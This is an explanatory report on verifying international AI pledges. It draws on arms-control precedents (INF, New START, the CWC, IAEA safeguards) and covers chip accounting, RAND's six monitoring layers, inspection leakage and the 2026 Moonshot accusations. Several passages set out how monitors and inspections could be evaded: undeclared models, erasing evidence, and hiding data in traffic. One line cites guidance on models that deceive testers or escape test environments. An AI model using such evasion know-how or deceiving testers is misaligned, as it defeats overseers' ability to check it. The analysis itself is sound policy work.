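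### Models that nobody has declared

Even perfect attestation covers only the machines that send reports. The company in the example could serve the approved model to the public, with valid signatures, while running a stronger one in another building for its own researchers or for a government's hackers. One copy would need only a few servers, which the company could rent abroad. The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions renting in other jurisdictions as a way around checks that depend on where chips are located.

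Widespread use would be easier to notice. Scher and Thiergart expect that a much more capable model would bring large economic or military benefits, and that outsiders could recognise some of them. But they say two important uses, AI research and cyber operations, may be hard to detect. These are among the uses a rival would worry about most. They recommend interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work to detect them.

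How much this matters depends on the pledge. A hidden internal model would not breach a promise to test models before selling them, but a secret sale to a favoured client would breach a promise of restricted access. The pledge could require every commercial customer to demand an attestation and keep it for inspectors. This would protect customers who suspected they were getting a worse model than they had paid for, but a client who secretly received a stronger one would have no reason to complain. The developer could account for every hour its chips have worked and show that too few hours remained to run another model, but someone would first have to visit the data centres and count the chips.

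## Inspecting data centres and laboratories on site

For decades, governments have let foreign inspectors count missiles, chemical weapons and nuclear fuel on their territory, but none is known to have let another government's inspectors into its AI data centres to verify a pledge. Under the missile treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention and nuclear safeguards, the host first declares what it has, and inspectors then check the declaration. Under all three, some hosts have left things out or stopped cooperating.

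### Missile factories and bases

The US-Soviet agreements of the 1970s limited silos and submarines, which satellites could count. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned every ground-launched missile with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many of these missiles travelled on trucks and spent most of their time in sheds. Satellites could photograph a missile being destroyed, but they could not show whether another remained in a warehouse. By then, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was willing to let inspectors in.

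Each side gave the other a list of its missiles and launchers and the places where it made or kept them. Inspectors from the other side checked the lists and watched the destruction of 2,692 missiles by 1991. They could return to listed sites at short notice until 2001, but had no right to visit unlisted sites.

The hardest site to check was a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. It still made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. Up to 30 American inspectors therefore lived beside the factory and watched its gate day and night. They measured vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile and X-rayed missile canisters with a machine called CargoScan. It showed only a narrow slice of the contents, enough to tell the two types apart without revealing the rest of the design. Soviet inspectors similarly monitored a rocket plant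 in Utah.

Engineers had begun developing equipment for such checks years before the treaty. Even so, the Soviet side sent missiles out unscanned in March 1990 during a dispute over how CargoScan should work, and the two governments had to negotiate new procedures.

A worse dispute began in 2014, after the inspections had ended, when the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it. In January 2019 Russia showed foreign military attachés a launcher and what it said was the missile's canister, but nobody could judge the missile's range from those. The United States left the treaty that August.

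New START, in force from February 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Twice a year the two sides exchanged figures on their missiles, bombers and launchers. Each missile had its own identification number, and its owner reported when it moved. The treaty allowed each side up to 18 visits a year, ten to bases with deployed weapons and eight to places with only undeployed ones. At a missile base, the hosts first stated how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose a missile, and the hosts opened its nose but kept the warheads under covers, so the inspectors could count them but not see their design. Because the hosts had to declare the counts before they knew which missile the inspectors would choose, a few visits could test a declaration about hundreds of missiles.

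Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, Russia refused to resume them. It suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023 and stopped exchanging data. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, neither side had inspected the other for almost six years.

### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, it provides for inspections. Members declare any chemical weapons they hold and civilian plants that could help to make them. The threshold for declaring a plant depends on the chemical. A site that makes a nerve agent for research must declare it if it produces more than 100 grams a year. For phosgene, a First World War gas that industry now uses in bulk, the threshold is 30 tonnes a year.

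The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. They monitored the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of declared stockpiles, which ended in July 2023. They also visit ordinary chemical companies, which need to keep their recipes and customers confidential. In sensitive places the convention allows *managed access*, under which the host may cover equipment, log off computers, put away papers, or let inspectors pick a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. A host that withholds something must make a reasonable effort to show in another way that it is not hiding a breach.

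The convention provides for *challenge inspections* of undeclared sites. Any member can demand that inspectors visit any place in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop the visit only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country, and may keep the team out of the site for up to 108 hours after it arrives. Inspectors can watch the exits while they wait.

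No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. An accuser that finds nothing will be embarrassed, may have to reveal how its suspicions arose, and can expect a demand for an inspection in return. The convention's most serious failures happened while the right to request these inspections went unused. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared stock, but in April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, and a joint UN-OPCW investigation held the Syrian government responsible. Russia finished destroying its declared weapons in September 2017. Six months later, somebody poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in England with a nerve agent that Russia had never declared. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility.

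### Nuclear fuel

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Countries that have renounced nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material and the plants that handle it. The agency's inspectors weigh and sample the material, put seals on containers, and install cameras to record between visits. The agency keeps the declarations confidential, and a country can reject an individual inspector.

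The books of each plant should satisfy a simple balance:

amount missing = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

Because no measurement is perfect, the gap is rarely exactly zero, and the agency needs a rule for when it is large enough to matter.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines which of 24 IAEA tools could work for AI. The tools draw on states' reports, inspectors' findings, and other sources such as news reports and tips from other governments. Krawec attributes much of the IAEA system's success to comparing these sources, because a state's false report then has to match evidence that the state does not control.

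Before the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited Iraq's nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared fuel in order. They missed Iraq's secret work on uranium enrichment, some of which took place in other buildings at the same centre. The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, under which participating countries declare more of their activities and admit inspectors to more places at short notice. In North Korea, inspectors did detect a false declaration in 1992, when their samples showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused access to two suspected waste sites, expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006.

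### What each AI pledge would need

Inspections for AI could follow the same order. A state would declare its chips and sites, inspectors would count and seal the chips, and instruments would monitor their use. Interviews and evaluators inside laboratories could then cover what the instruments missed.

| Step | Pledges that need it |
|---|---|
| Declare chips and sites | Limits on building, and any duty to test or give notice that starts at a compute threshold |
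| Count and seal chips | Limits on building |
| Monitor use | Limits on building, restricted access, and testing if the model on sale must be the tested one |
| Interview staff | Limits on building, restricted access, and testing of closed models |
| Receive evaluators in laboratories | Testing before release, restricted access and limits on building |

A pledge against open release needs none of these steps, and neither does simple advance notice.

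### Declaring and counting the chips

Krawec suggests a confidential "hardware inventory report" for each data centre, which would list its chips, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems and go to a central authority. She thinks this will be hard to achieve soon because no such authority exists to demand the reports. But the United States and Russia exchanged far more sensitive lists under New START without an international agency, so two governments could do the same for chips.

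Krawec thinks an open database of news, patents, company announcements and shipping records would be much easier, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. The IAEA has one for nuclear matters that is updated twice a day. Software collects the entries, and analysts confirm or discard them. For AI, such a database could help inspectors notice a building missing from a declaration.

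Inspectors would need to recognise individual chips, because otherwise a host could show them the same chips in two places. Chips such as Nvidia's H100 contain a secret key that could identify them electronically. *Verification for International AI Governance* also mentions the cheaper method of sticking glitter to each chip and photographing the pattern. The flakes fall at random, so the pattern would be very hard to copy.

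Inspectors can then use the nuclear balance for chips, which are easier to count than plutonium. Suppose a data centre starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 20,000 and scraps 5,000. Inspectors should find 115,000. If they find 114,600, then 400 are missing. At the speed assumed in the earlier training-run estimates, 400 H100s could do 10²⁴ FLOP in about 72 days.

The inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. If the host had replaced those 400 with dummies, checking about 860 chips at random would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Sampling matters because it would be impossible to inspect all of the world's millions of AI chips frequently. *Verification for International AI Governance* therefore proposes that inspectors check a data centre thoroughly once, and return for repairs, random checks or a specific suspicion.

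Seals and cameras would show whether anyone had moved or opened the equipment between visits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* borrows another practice from nuclear inspections, in which inspectors compare a building with its plans during construction and look for hidden rooms.

None of these measures would find chips at an undeclared site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests following a random sample of chips from the factory until their owners destroy them, though chips already in use would be harder to trace. The parties could also agree to challenge inspections, but the Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable would be too slow, because a host could erase every model on the site in the 108 hours it allows. Inspectors would learn very little from a carefully erased disk, whereas nerve agents can leave traces in soil and pipes for years. The remaining power lines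 and cooling plant would prove only that the building had been a data centre.

### Monitoring what the chips do

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, published in 2025 and known for its "six layers", is a working paper from RAND, an American research institute, and has not been through peer review. Its researchers drew on existing studies and 18 interviews with experts. They divide the task into two questions: whether the work a state declares follows the rules, and whether the state is also doing work that it has not declared. They propose six largely separate ways to answer both:

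1. Security features inside the chips record what the chips do and sign the record.
2. Devices on the network cables, known as taps, copy a random sample of the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work.
3. Sensors measure power use and other physical signs, while trusted computers repeat parts of the declared work.
4. Employees report breaches through a protected whistleblower programme.
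5. Inspectors interview employees.
6. Intelligence agencies look for breaches on their own.

The first method, remote attestation, depends on the chip's maker. Taps and sensors are separate devices, so both countries could take them apart and examine them, and technicians could add them to chips already in use. But these devices monitor the chips from outside, so inspectors would have to infer what the chips are doing.

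The third method resembles the nuclear balance, but for computing time. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, which provide 900,000 chip-days in 90 days. The developer declares what it trained and which requests it answered, and the inspectors work out how many chip-days this should have taken. If their estimate could be wrong by 5 per cent, 45,000 chip-days might be missing without anyone noticing. That is enough for about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is above the training limit in MIRI's draft. The RAND researchers accept that such sensors suit agreements that can tolerate a fairly large error. They designed all six methods for work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months, far more than a run at MIRI's limit needs.

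Verifying a pledge to restrict access requires a check on what leaves the building, like the one at the Votkinsk gate. A data centre that sends its users a billion tokens of text a day transmits about four gigabytes. If monitors capped its outgoing traffic at that level, copying out a two-terabyte model would take 500 days, even if the site sent nothing else. A service a thousand times busier could leak the same model in half a day under an equivalent cap, so a cap would be more useful at a research site than at one serving the public. Guards would still have to stop people from carrying out drives. *Verification for International AI Governance* warns that even a monitor who sees all the traffic won't fully understand it, so a host could hide stolen data inside ordinary messages.

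### How soon the equipment could be ready

*Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford study of 2025, deliberately makes four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can train a large model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.
- Better methods quickly make the same chips more capable.
- Armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work.
- Treaties might have to regulate even that secret work in detail.

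The researchers reason that a system designed for these conditions should also work in easier ones. They judged several kinds of agreement under the conditions at the time and after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for a shared international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies in computer systems | No | Maybe |
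| Rules on what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Rules on weapons that use AI | Very limited | Limited |

The third row matters most for a pledge on building or testing models. The study estimates that separate monitoring devices could take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and install. New security features inside chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips, because manufacturers would have to design them and owners would have to replace old hardware. Large-scale checks of either kind would need at least a year of preparation, perhaps several.

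The RAND researchers are more cautious and give no dates. They say whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soonest because they need no new technology. The technical methods, they say, could probably be evaded until much more research is done. The best network taps would require manufacturers to redesign equipment that sits next to the chips, and complete coverage could take millions of devices. Replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

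The two studies do not quite contradict each other, since a simple device might be ready in months while a system that can withstand a hostile state takes much longer. Miles Brundage contributed to both, so they are not entirely independent. Work on real equipment has started on a small scale. In 2026 Amodo, which builds such devices, was preparing a trial of network taps and repeated calculations on one rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, was running a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. Neither project comes close to equipping whole data centres, so the estimate of several months looks optimistic unless governments pay for a much larger effort.

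### Interviewing staff

An interviewer can ask why the company trained a model and who has used it, which inspectors cannot learn from a power meter. Large-scale cheating also takes many people. The RAND researchers counted 287 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 on Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 on Google's Gemini. Not all of them would know about a breach, but the lists probably also leave out people who might, such as the technicians who maintain the data centres.

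To make it harder to silence staff, the researchers would have employees meet the inspectors regularly in person. Employees could also read some of the company's declarations in confidence and point out anything false. To protect secrets, inspectors could ask only questions on a narrow list that both governments had approved. The researchers also mention better lie detectors but do not recommend developing them, because governments could easily abuse them.

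*Verification for International AI Governance* treats interviews as much less reliable when the stakes are high. A government planning to cheat could keep anyone who knew about it away from the inspectors. Interviews would therefore work better against a company that hid something from its government than against a government that ordered the breach. They may also become less useful as AI systems take over more of the research and fewer people know what a laboratory is doing.

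### Evaluators inside laboratories

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed a more permanent presence of independent evaluators inside AI laboratories. In a September 2026 interview with The Indian Express, the China technology analyst Poe Zhao compared this plan with the powers that Chinese regulators already have.

| | Amodei's resident evaluators | Chinese regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | Outside experts independent of the company | Government officials |
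| When | Throughout development | Some checks before launch, others afterwards |
| What they can examine | The training process, with the access of an employee | Training data, its labelling, algorithms and risks before launch |
| What brings the rules into play | The model shows a specified dangerous ability | The company offers a service to the public in mainland China |
| Legal status | A proposal, not US regulation | Binding rules |

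The Chinese powers have the advantage of already existing, but their main gap is that they apply only to public services. Zhao says that publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as a public service, and a model that a company keeps for itself would seem to fall outside the rules too. Chinese guidance warns about models that deceive their testers or escape from test environments, and asks developers to check safety during training, but it gives no outside evaluator a legal right to stay and watch.

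Resident evaluators could notice a dangerous ability months before a release, and see whether the company was training a stronger model than the one it had submitted for testing. But they would have to be independent in practice, because an evaluator whom the company can dismiss has a reason to be lenient. The inspectors at Votkinsk had that independence because they worked for the other government under a treaty.

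Neither system gives a foreign government any access, and Beijing has reason to be wary of Amodei's version. Zhao points out that Amodei's essay combines slower development with measures to preserve the American lead, including a block on chip sales to China. A pledge could let each country appoint its own evaluators and give the other the right to question them and check a sample of their records. That would be easier to accept than a Chinese official working inside Anthropic, but it would be weaker, because a government that wanted to cheat could tell its own evaluators what to report.

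### What an inspection can give away

An inspection thorough enough to prove that a state is keeping its promise may also help the inspecting state attack or overtake it. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this is a main reason arms control is so rare. With AI, an inspector might learn where important data centres are or how a laboratory designs its systems, or, worst of all, might obtain a model's weights.

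The fear of spying has some basis. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s partly because he feared that they would expose the forces protecting his regime. In January 1999 American officials acknowledged to The New York Times that US spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Some Iranian officials accused the agency of passing information to Israel. A government that regards its data centres as military assets would consider both cases before disclosing their locations.

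The Oxford researchers suggest putting sensitive chips in sealed containers. After inspectors examined a container, the host would move it to a secret place while instruments inside continued to record what the chips did. But even a harmless-looking measurement can reveal the location. If an instrument records the exact time at which it detects a loud sound or an electromagnetic pulse, an analyst with several such recordings can work out where it is. The host would have to keep those records inside a protected system and check the software that analysed them. The researchers say the idea needs further work.

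**Designs.** The same researchers are optimistic about ordinary visits, because a visitor to a data centre sees mainly the building, the equipment and the connections, which are what an inspector needs to check. They advise governments not to put AI chips beside secret military equipment. Managed access, such as covering anything unrelated to the pledge, could also help. Companies may be more worried than the researchers, since competitors would like to copy how they arrange chips and cables.

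**Weights.** The main risk of leaking model weights comes from the monitoring devices. A tap on a network cable may carry the model itself. Even a power meter can leak data from a chip in secure mode if it takes a thousand readings a second, because it picks up tiny variations. Averaging the readings over a longer period avoids this but makes the sensor less precise. The RAND researchers propose that both countries design the devices together, take apart a random sample, keep the devices off the internet, and limit their reports to a few words or a pass or fail. People might sometimes have to examine a suspicious result in more detail. If AI auditors become reliable enough, one could do this instead, and the parties could erase its memory afterwards.

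Most doubts about these remedies concern the hardware. Nobody can fully check a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a hidden back door might escape inspection. The Oxford researchers would therefore build the monitoring devices from older, simpler chips that both countries could make together. This may solve the problem for those devices, but the AI chips they monitor would still be too complex to check. The study also cites 2024 research that found few institutions, if any, could withstand a sustained attack by the most capable states. An American or Chinese developer would install equipment approved by one of those states next to its most valuable files.

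Governments could also delay the checks until any company secrets they might expose were out of date. A delay of a few months might be acceptable when checking a limit on building models, although a developer could use a forbidden model in the meantime. Governments could not wait as long to check a promise to test a model before release, because the other government needs the result before the model goes on sale, when the company's secrets are still worth stealing.

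## Judging the evidence and answering a suspected breach

Evidence from satellites, model tests and inspectors rarely proves a breach, so a government has to decide how much evidence is enough to act on. American officials needed a standard for this in the 1970s, when they asked the Senate to accept treaties that nobody could verify perfectly.

### How much cheating matters, and how soon

In 1979 Defense Secretary Harold Brown defended SALT II by arguing that its verification was "adequate". He meant that the United States could detect cheating large enough to threaten its security in time to respond. The Reagan administration thought this too lenient and demanded "effective" verification. But when its adviser Paul Nitze defined the new term for senators in 1988, he also described detecting any militarily significant breach early enough to deny the other side the benefit. In practice, the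 administration applied the newer standard by asking for more evidence, especially from inspectors on the ground.

Neither definition includes numbers, but the International Atomic Energy Agency has chosen some for nuclear material. Its *significant quantity* is roughly the amount from which a state could make one bomb: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. Its *timeliness goals* set how soon inspectors should notice that such an amount has gone missing, based on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts.

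| Material | Time needed to make bomb parts | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | About a week to three weeks | One month |
| Plutonium still inside spent fuel | One to three months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | Three months to a year | One year |

These figures are compromises. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and in 1995 the American analysts Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine argued that the agency should divide its quantities by eight. The one-month goal is also too slow to catch a well-prepared state before it has finished. A plant that separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year, with a measurement error of 1 per cent, could lose 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, within the margin of error. But inspectors can use the goals to decide how often to visit and how accurate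 their instruments should be, and governments can use them to see what the agency is trying to catch.

A limit on training AI models could have a threshold like the "significant quantity" in nuclear safeguards, stated in FLOP, because a small overrun may do no harm. A threshold would not work for a pledge against open release, because anyone who gets a single copy of the weights has the whole model.

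### "In time" when a release takes minutes

At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, a developer could upload them in about 37 minutes. No government could detect the upload, check the model and persuade anyone to stop it in that time.

A timeliness goal for release therefore has to count from some other event. The parties could count backwards from publication, as the draft clause does by requiring 30 days' notice for very large models. This gives the other government time to object, but only if the developer obeys the rule. The parties could also count forwards, from publication to the first serious misuse. Nobody knows how long that interval is, but defenders can use it to fix the software the model is good at attacking. A first official test result within a week would be a reasonable goal, since the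 American testing centre CAISI has already worked that fast.

A third deadline is the release of the developer's next model. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 in August, so a verdict on the first model that took three months would have come too late to influence the second. Nitze's test, which requires denying a violator the benefit of the breach, is easier to meet when the deadline is the next release. A government cannot recall the weights, but before another release it can still make the company lose customers or its home state lose some advantage under the agreement.

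If a model's owner uses it internally and in secret, no public event marks the start of the deadline. The owner benefits from the first day of use, so the deadline would have to run from the end of training, which outsiders may never observe.

### What one alarm is worth

Suppose analysts think there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is secretly training a forbidden model. Their sensor, which detects 80 per cent of breaches and gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of innocent cases, then goes off.

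Of 1,000 such situations, 50 would be breaches, and the sensor would catch 40 of them. The other 950 would be innocent, and the sensor would raise a false alarm in 95. So 40 of the 135 alarms would be real, and the chance of a breach after an alarm is about 30 per cent. The sensor is fairly good, but most of its alarms are false because breaches are rare.

The same calculation is quicker with odds:

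odds after the alarm = odds before × (0.80 ÷ 0.10)

The odds of a breach start at 1 to 19, and each independent alarm multiplies them by eight. Two alarms therefore raise the odds to 64 to 19, a probability of about 77 per cent. If the first sensor sounds an alarm but the second does not, the probability is about 9 per cent.

| Chance of a breach at the start | After one alarm | After two independent alarms |
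|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 39% |
| 5% | 30% | 77% |
| 20% | 67% | 94% |

Two honest governments can look at the same evidence and disagree. One that distrusted the suspect from the start may be convinced of a breach while a neutral government still thinks the suspect is probably innocent.

The figures for two alarms assume that the sensors make mistakes independently, but often they do not. Two agencies may have bought the same satellite picture, or a newspaper and a minister may be relying on the same informant. Suppose that the second source merely repeats the first half the time, and otherwise judges for itself. After the first source raises an alarm, the second will raise one too in 90 per cent of real breaches and 55 per cent of innocent cases. The second alarm then multiplies the odds of a breach by only 1.6, which raises the probability from 30 to 41 per cent instead of to 77. If the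 second source always repeats the first, its alarm adds no evidence. Analysts should therefore trace each report to its original source before counting it.

How sure a government needs to be depends on what it plans to do. If acting against an innocent state would do harm F, and ignoring a real breach would do harm M, acting makes sense when the chance of a breach exceeds

F ÷ (F + M)

A private question does little harm to an innocent government. If that harm is one nineteenth of the harm of ignoring a breach, asking is worthwhile when the probability of a breach is above 5 per cent. If bombing an innocent factory would be nine times as bad as leaving a guilty one alone, the threshold is 90 per cent, so two alarms that put the probability at 77 per cent would not justify it. Nobody can measure these harms exactly, but the formula helps to explain why it would be a mistake to use the same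 standard of proof for every response.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In the summer of 1983, American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because one deep inland could help guide interceptors towards incoming warheads. This radar stood hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space, and the treaty allowed such radars anywhere.

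The two countries argued about the radar for six years. In September 1987 Soviet officials let three American congressmen walk through the unfinished building, and they came away doubting that it could direct a missile defence. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the treaty, and his government agreed to dismantle it. Accounts from former Soviet officials suggest that the military had wanted an ordinary early-warning radar, not the missile-defence radar many Americans had feared, and put it inland because building in the frozen far north would have cost more.

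The rule on location worked well because satellites could check it. The exemption for tracking space objects depended on what the radar was for, which gave the Soviet Union its excuse. An AI pledge that exempted models made "for defensive research" would invite the same argument. The six-year delay did little damage because the radar never went into operation, but a published model would have been in use the whole time.

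### The "yellow rain" charge

In September 1981, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced physical evidence that fungal poisons had been used as weapons in South-East Asia, and his government blamed the Soviet Union and its allies. Refugees from Laos had described yellow drops that fell from aircraft and made people ill. An American university laboratory had found the poisons on a leaf and stem from Cambodia.

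Other scientists examined the yellow spots and found mostly pollen. Matthew Meselson, who later investigated the Sverdlovsk outbreak, proposed with colleagues that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees, which sometimes leave the nest in large numbers and defecate in flight. British and US Army laboratories tested many more samples without confirming the poisons, and follow-up interviews weakened some of the refugees' accounts. The US government never withdrew the charge, and a few specialists still think that attacks of some kind took place.

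The samples had passed through several hands before they reached a laboratory, with no reliable record of who had held them. More seriously, nobody had first checked how often yellow spots appear where there has been no attack, so the investigators did not know their false alarm rate and could not judge how strongly a positive sample supported the claim of an attack.

### The factory in Khartoum

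On 20 August 1998, thirteen days after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa, US cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan, killing a watchman. American officials said the plant was linked to Osama bin Laden and to chemical weapons. Their main physical evidence was one soil sample that an agent had secretly collected near the factory. It reportedly contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX.

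The United States hit the building it had aimed at, a plant it suspected of making chemical weapons. James Lewis's CEPA article instead describes the strike as an inadvertent attack on a suspected biological weapons plant. If there was a mistake, it was about what the factory made. Officials first said they knew of no medicines produced there, but the plant supplied a large share of Sudan's medicines. A chemist working for the owner later found no EMPTA in fresh samples. The United States froze the owner's assets, then released them in 1999 when he sued. Several officials involved in the decision to strike continued to defend it.

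Even if the laboratory was right, a single sample from outside the fence could not show where the chemical came from or whether anyone at the factory knew about it. Sudan asked for a United Nations inquiry, which the United States opposed. Sudan had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the United States could not have demanded a challenge inspection, but it could have asked for a visit before firing. The request would have warned the owners, though they would have found it hard to move the factory or clean away traces of a nerve agent's ingredients.

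### Complaints under the Biological Weapons Convention

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have twice used its procedure for a formal consultative meeting. In October 1996, the crew of a Cuban airliner saw an American aircraft release a mist over Cuba. About two months later, Cuban officials found *Thrips palmi*, a crop-eating insect new to the island, in the province below the flight path. Cuba accused the United States of a biological attack. The United States replied that the pilot had released smoke so that the airliner could see him. The insect was already spreading through the Caribbean, so it could also have reached Cuba on its own. Members met in August 1997 and then submitted their opinions. The chairman reported that the technical complexity of the matter and the time that had passed made a definite conclusion impossible.

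In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of working on biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories. Both governments denied this and said that the American money paid for disease monitoring and safer storage. The members of the Biological Weapons Convention met in August and September without reaching a consensus. Russia then became the first state to take a complaint to the Security Council under the convention. On 2 November it proposed a commission of inquiry. Only Russia and China voted for the proposal. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten Council members abstained.

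Most governments considered the Russian charge baseless, but the result would probably have been no better if it had been true. Under the convention, an accuser can call a meeting where diplomats hear both sides, but nobody is required to collect samples, and the diplomats leave with their opinions unchanged.

The UN can investigate suspected uses of chemical or biological weapons through the Secretary-General's Mechanism, and no great power can veto the investigation. The General Assembly set up the mechanism in 1987, partly because of the disputes over yellow rain and Iraq's gas attacks on Iran. Any UN member can report a suspected use, and the Secretary-General can send a team to the site. The mechanism has no permanent staff, but in 2022 its roster listed about 500 experts, 40 consultants and 80 laboratories that governments had nominated.

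The Secretary-General has used the mechanism three times, always for chemical weapons. Teams found no proof of their use in Mozambique and Azerbaijan in 1992. In 2013, arranging access to Syria took about five months. The team was in Damascus when rockets filled with sarin hit the suburb of Ghouta that August, and it was taking samples there within a week. It confirmed the use of sarin but had no mandate to say who was responsible.

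The mechanism covers only the use of these weapons, so it could not have examined the factory in Khartoum and cannot examine an AI model. But a similar roster of laboratories could test published model weights under a release pledge.

### The accusations against Moonshot

An American accusation against the AI company Moonshot in 2026 illustrates these difficulties. On 22 July, six days after Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused it in a post on X of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3, which means training K3 on Fable's answers, according to AsiaOne's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. He also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s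 Fable to build Kimi K3* notes that the United States bars the sale of Nvidia's Blackwell line, which includes the GB300, to Chinese firms.

Kratsios presented no evidence in public, according to Exame's *Casa Branca acusa chinesa do Kimi K3 de burlar sanções* (2026). The day before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told Fox Business that officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, which reported his remarks, does not explain what the watermarks were or whether K3 had any. Like the yellow spots, such a pattern is weak evidence until someone has checked whether it also appears in models built without copying.

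In an earlier, more detailed complaint, Anthropic said that Moonshot had used fraudulent accounts to generate more than 3.4 million exchanges with its Claude models (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*). If true, this makes a later offence more likely, but does not show that K3 learned from Fable. Hamit also reports that some experts doubted that Fable could be the main source of K3's abilities, because the two models came out so close together.

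A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington called Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded". On 27 July the Chinese Ministry of Commerce said in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the distillation claims lacked evidence and a legal basis, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The statement does not mention chips. Moonshot did not immediately respond, but its head of enterprise business had already denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited a new architecture, according to UDN's *美點名「月之暗面」竊取技術 指控「蒸餾」Anthropic資料*.

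*OpenRouter Financials Suggest Steep Price For Possible Acquirer Stripe*, an article in The Information, cites three unnamed people who said Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells. This could be valuable independent evidence if the three worked at Moonshot or for its suppliers, but not if they had heard about the same intelligence as Kratsios. Readers have no way to tell which is the case. The Straits Times reported that it was unclear how many Blackwells the US government believed Moonshot had. Bloomberg had reported a deal that gave Moonshot the use of about 20,000 Nvidia chips through Alibaba, which would be a substantial part of its capacity.

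*Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report on loan records that appeared in November. The records described a contract for Moonshot to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips in the western Chinese city of Qingyang for 432 million yuan (about $65 million). The servers belonged to Lingmeixin, a Beijing company whose website describes it as a drone distributor. Lingmeixin had bought the servers from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks, and nobody has shown how that company got them.

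The records are better evidence than a post on X because a bank had filed them for its own reasons. Lianhe Zaobao's *文件显示月之暗面在中国租用英伟达顶级AI晶片* reports that the bank signed the loans on 4 August and filed them two days later in a database run by a unit of China's central bank. After Bloomberg asked for comment on 3 November, the entries no longer mentioned Moonshot. Moonshot said it had no current business relationship with Lingmeixin and knew nothing of the loans. The change might have corrected a false entry or removed a true one. An independent, reliably dated copy of the original would at least prove what the bank first filed.

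But the documents do not confirm what Kratsios said in July. The contract they describe dates from August, when K3 was already in use, and involves a different chip in a different country. At the usual eight chips per server, it covers 256 chips, far fewer than the 20,000 in the Alibaba deal. The documents make it more plausible that Moonshot uses restricted chips, but they do not show whether it trained K3 on them.

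Even proof that Moonshot used servers in Thailand might not have proved a breach. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) welcomed it as the end of a loophole that China had used for years. If renting chips abroad was a loophole in July, Moonshot may have done nothing illegal by renting some in Thailand. The loophole would not have covered owning the servers, or having them in China without a licence. Kratsios mentioned both buying and using, but did not say which servers were where.

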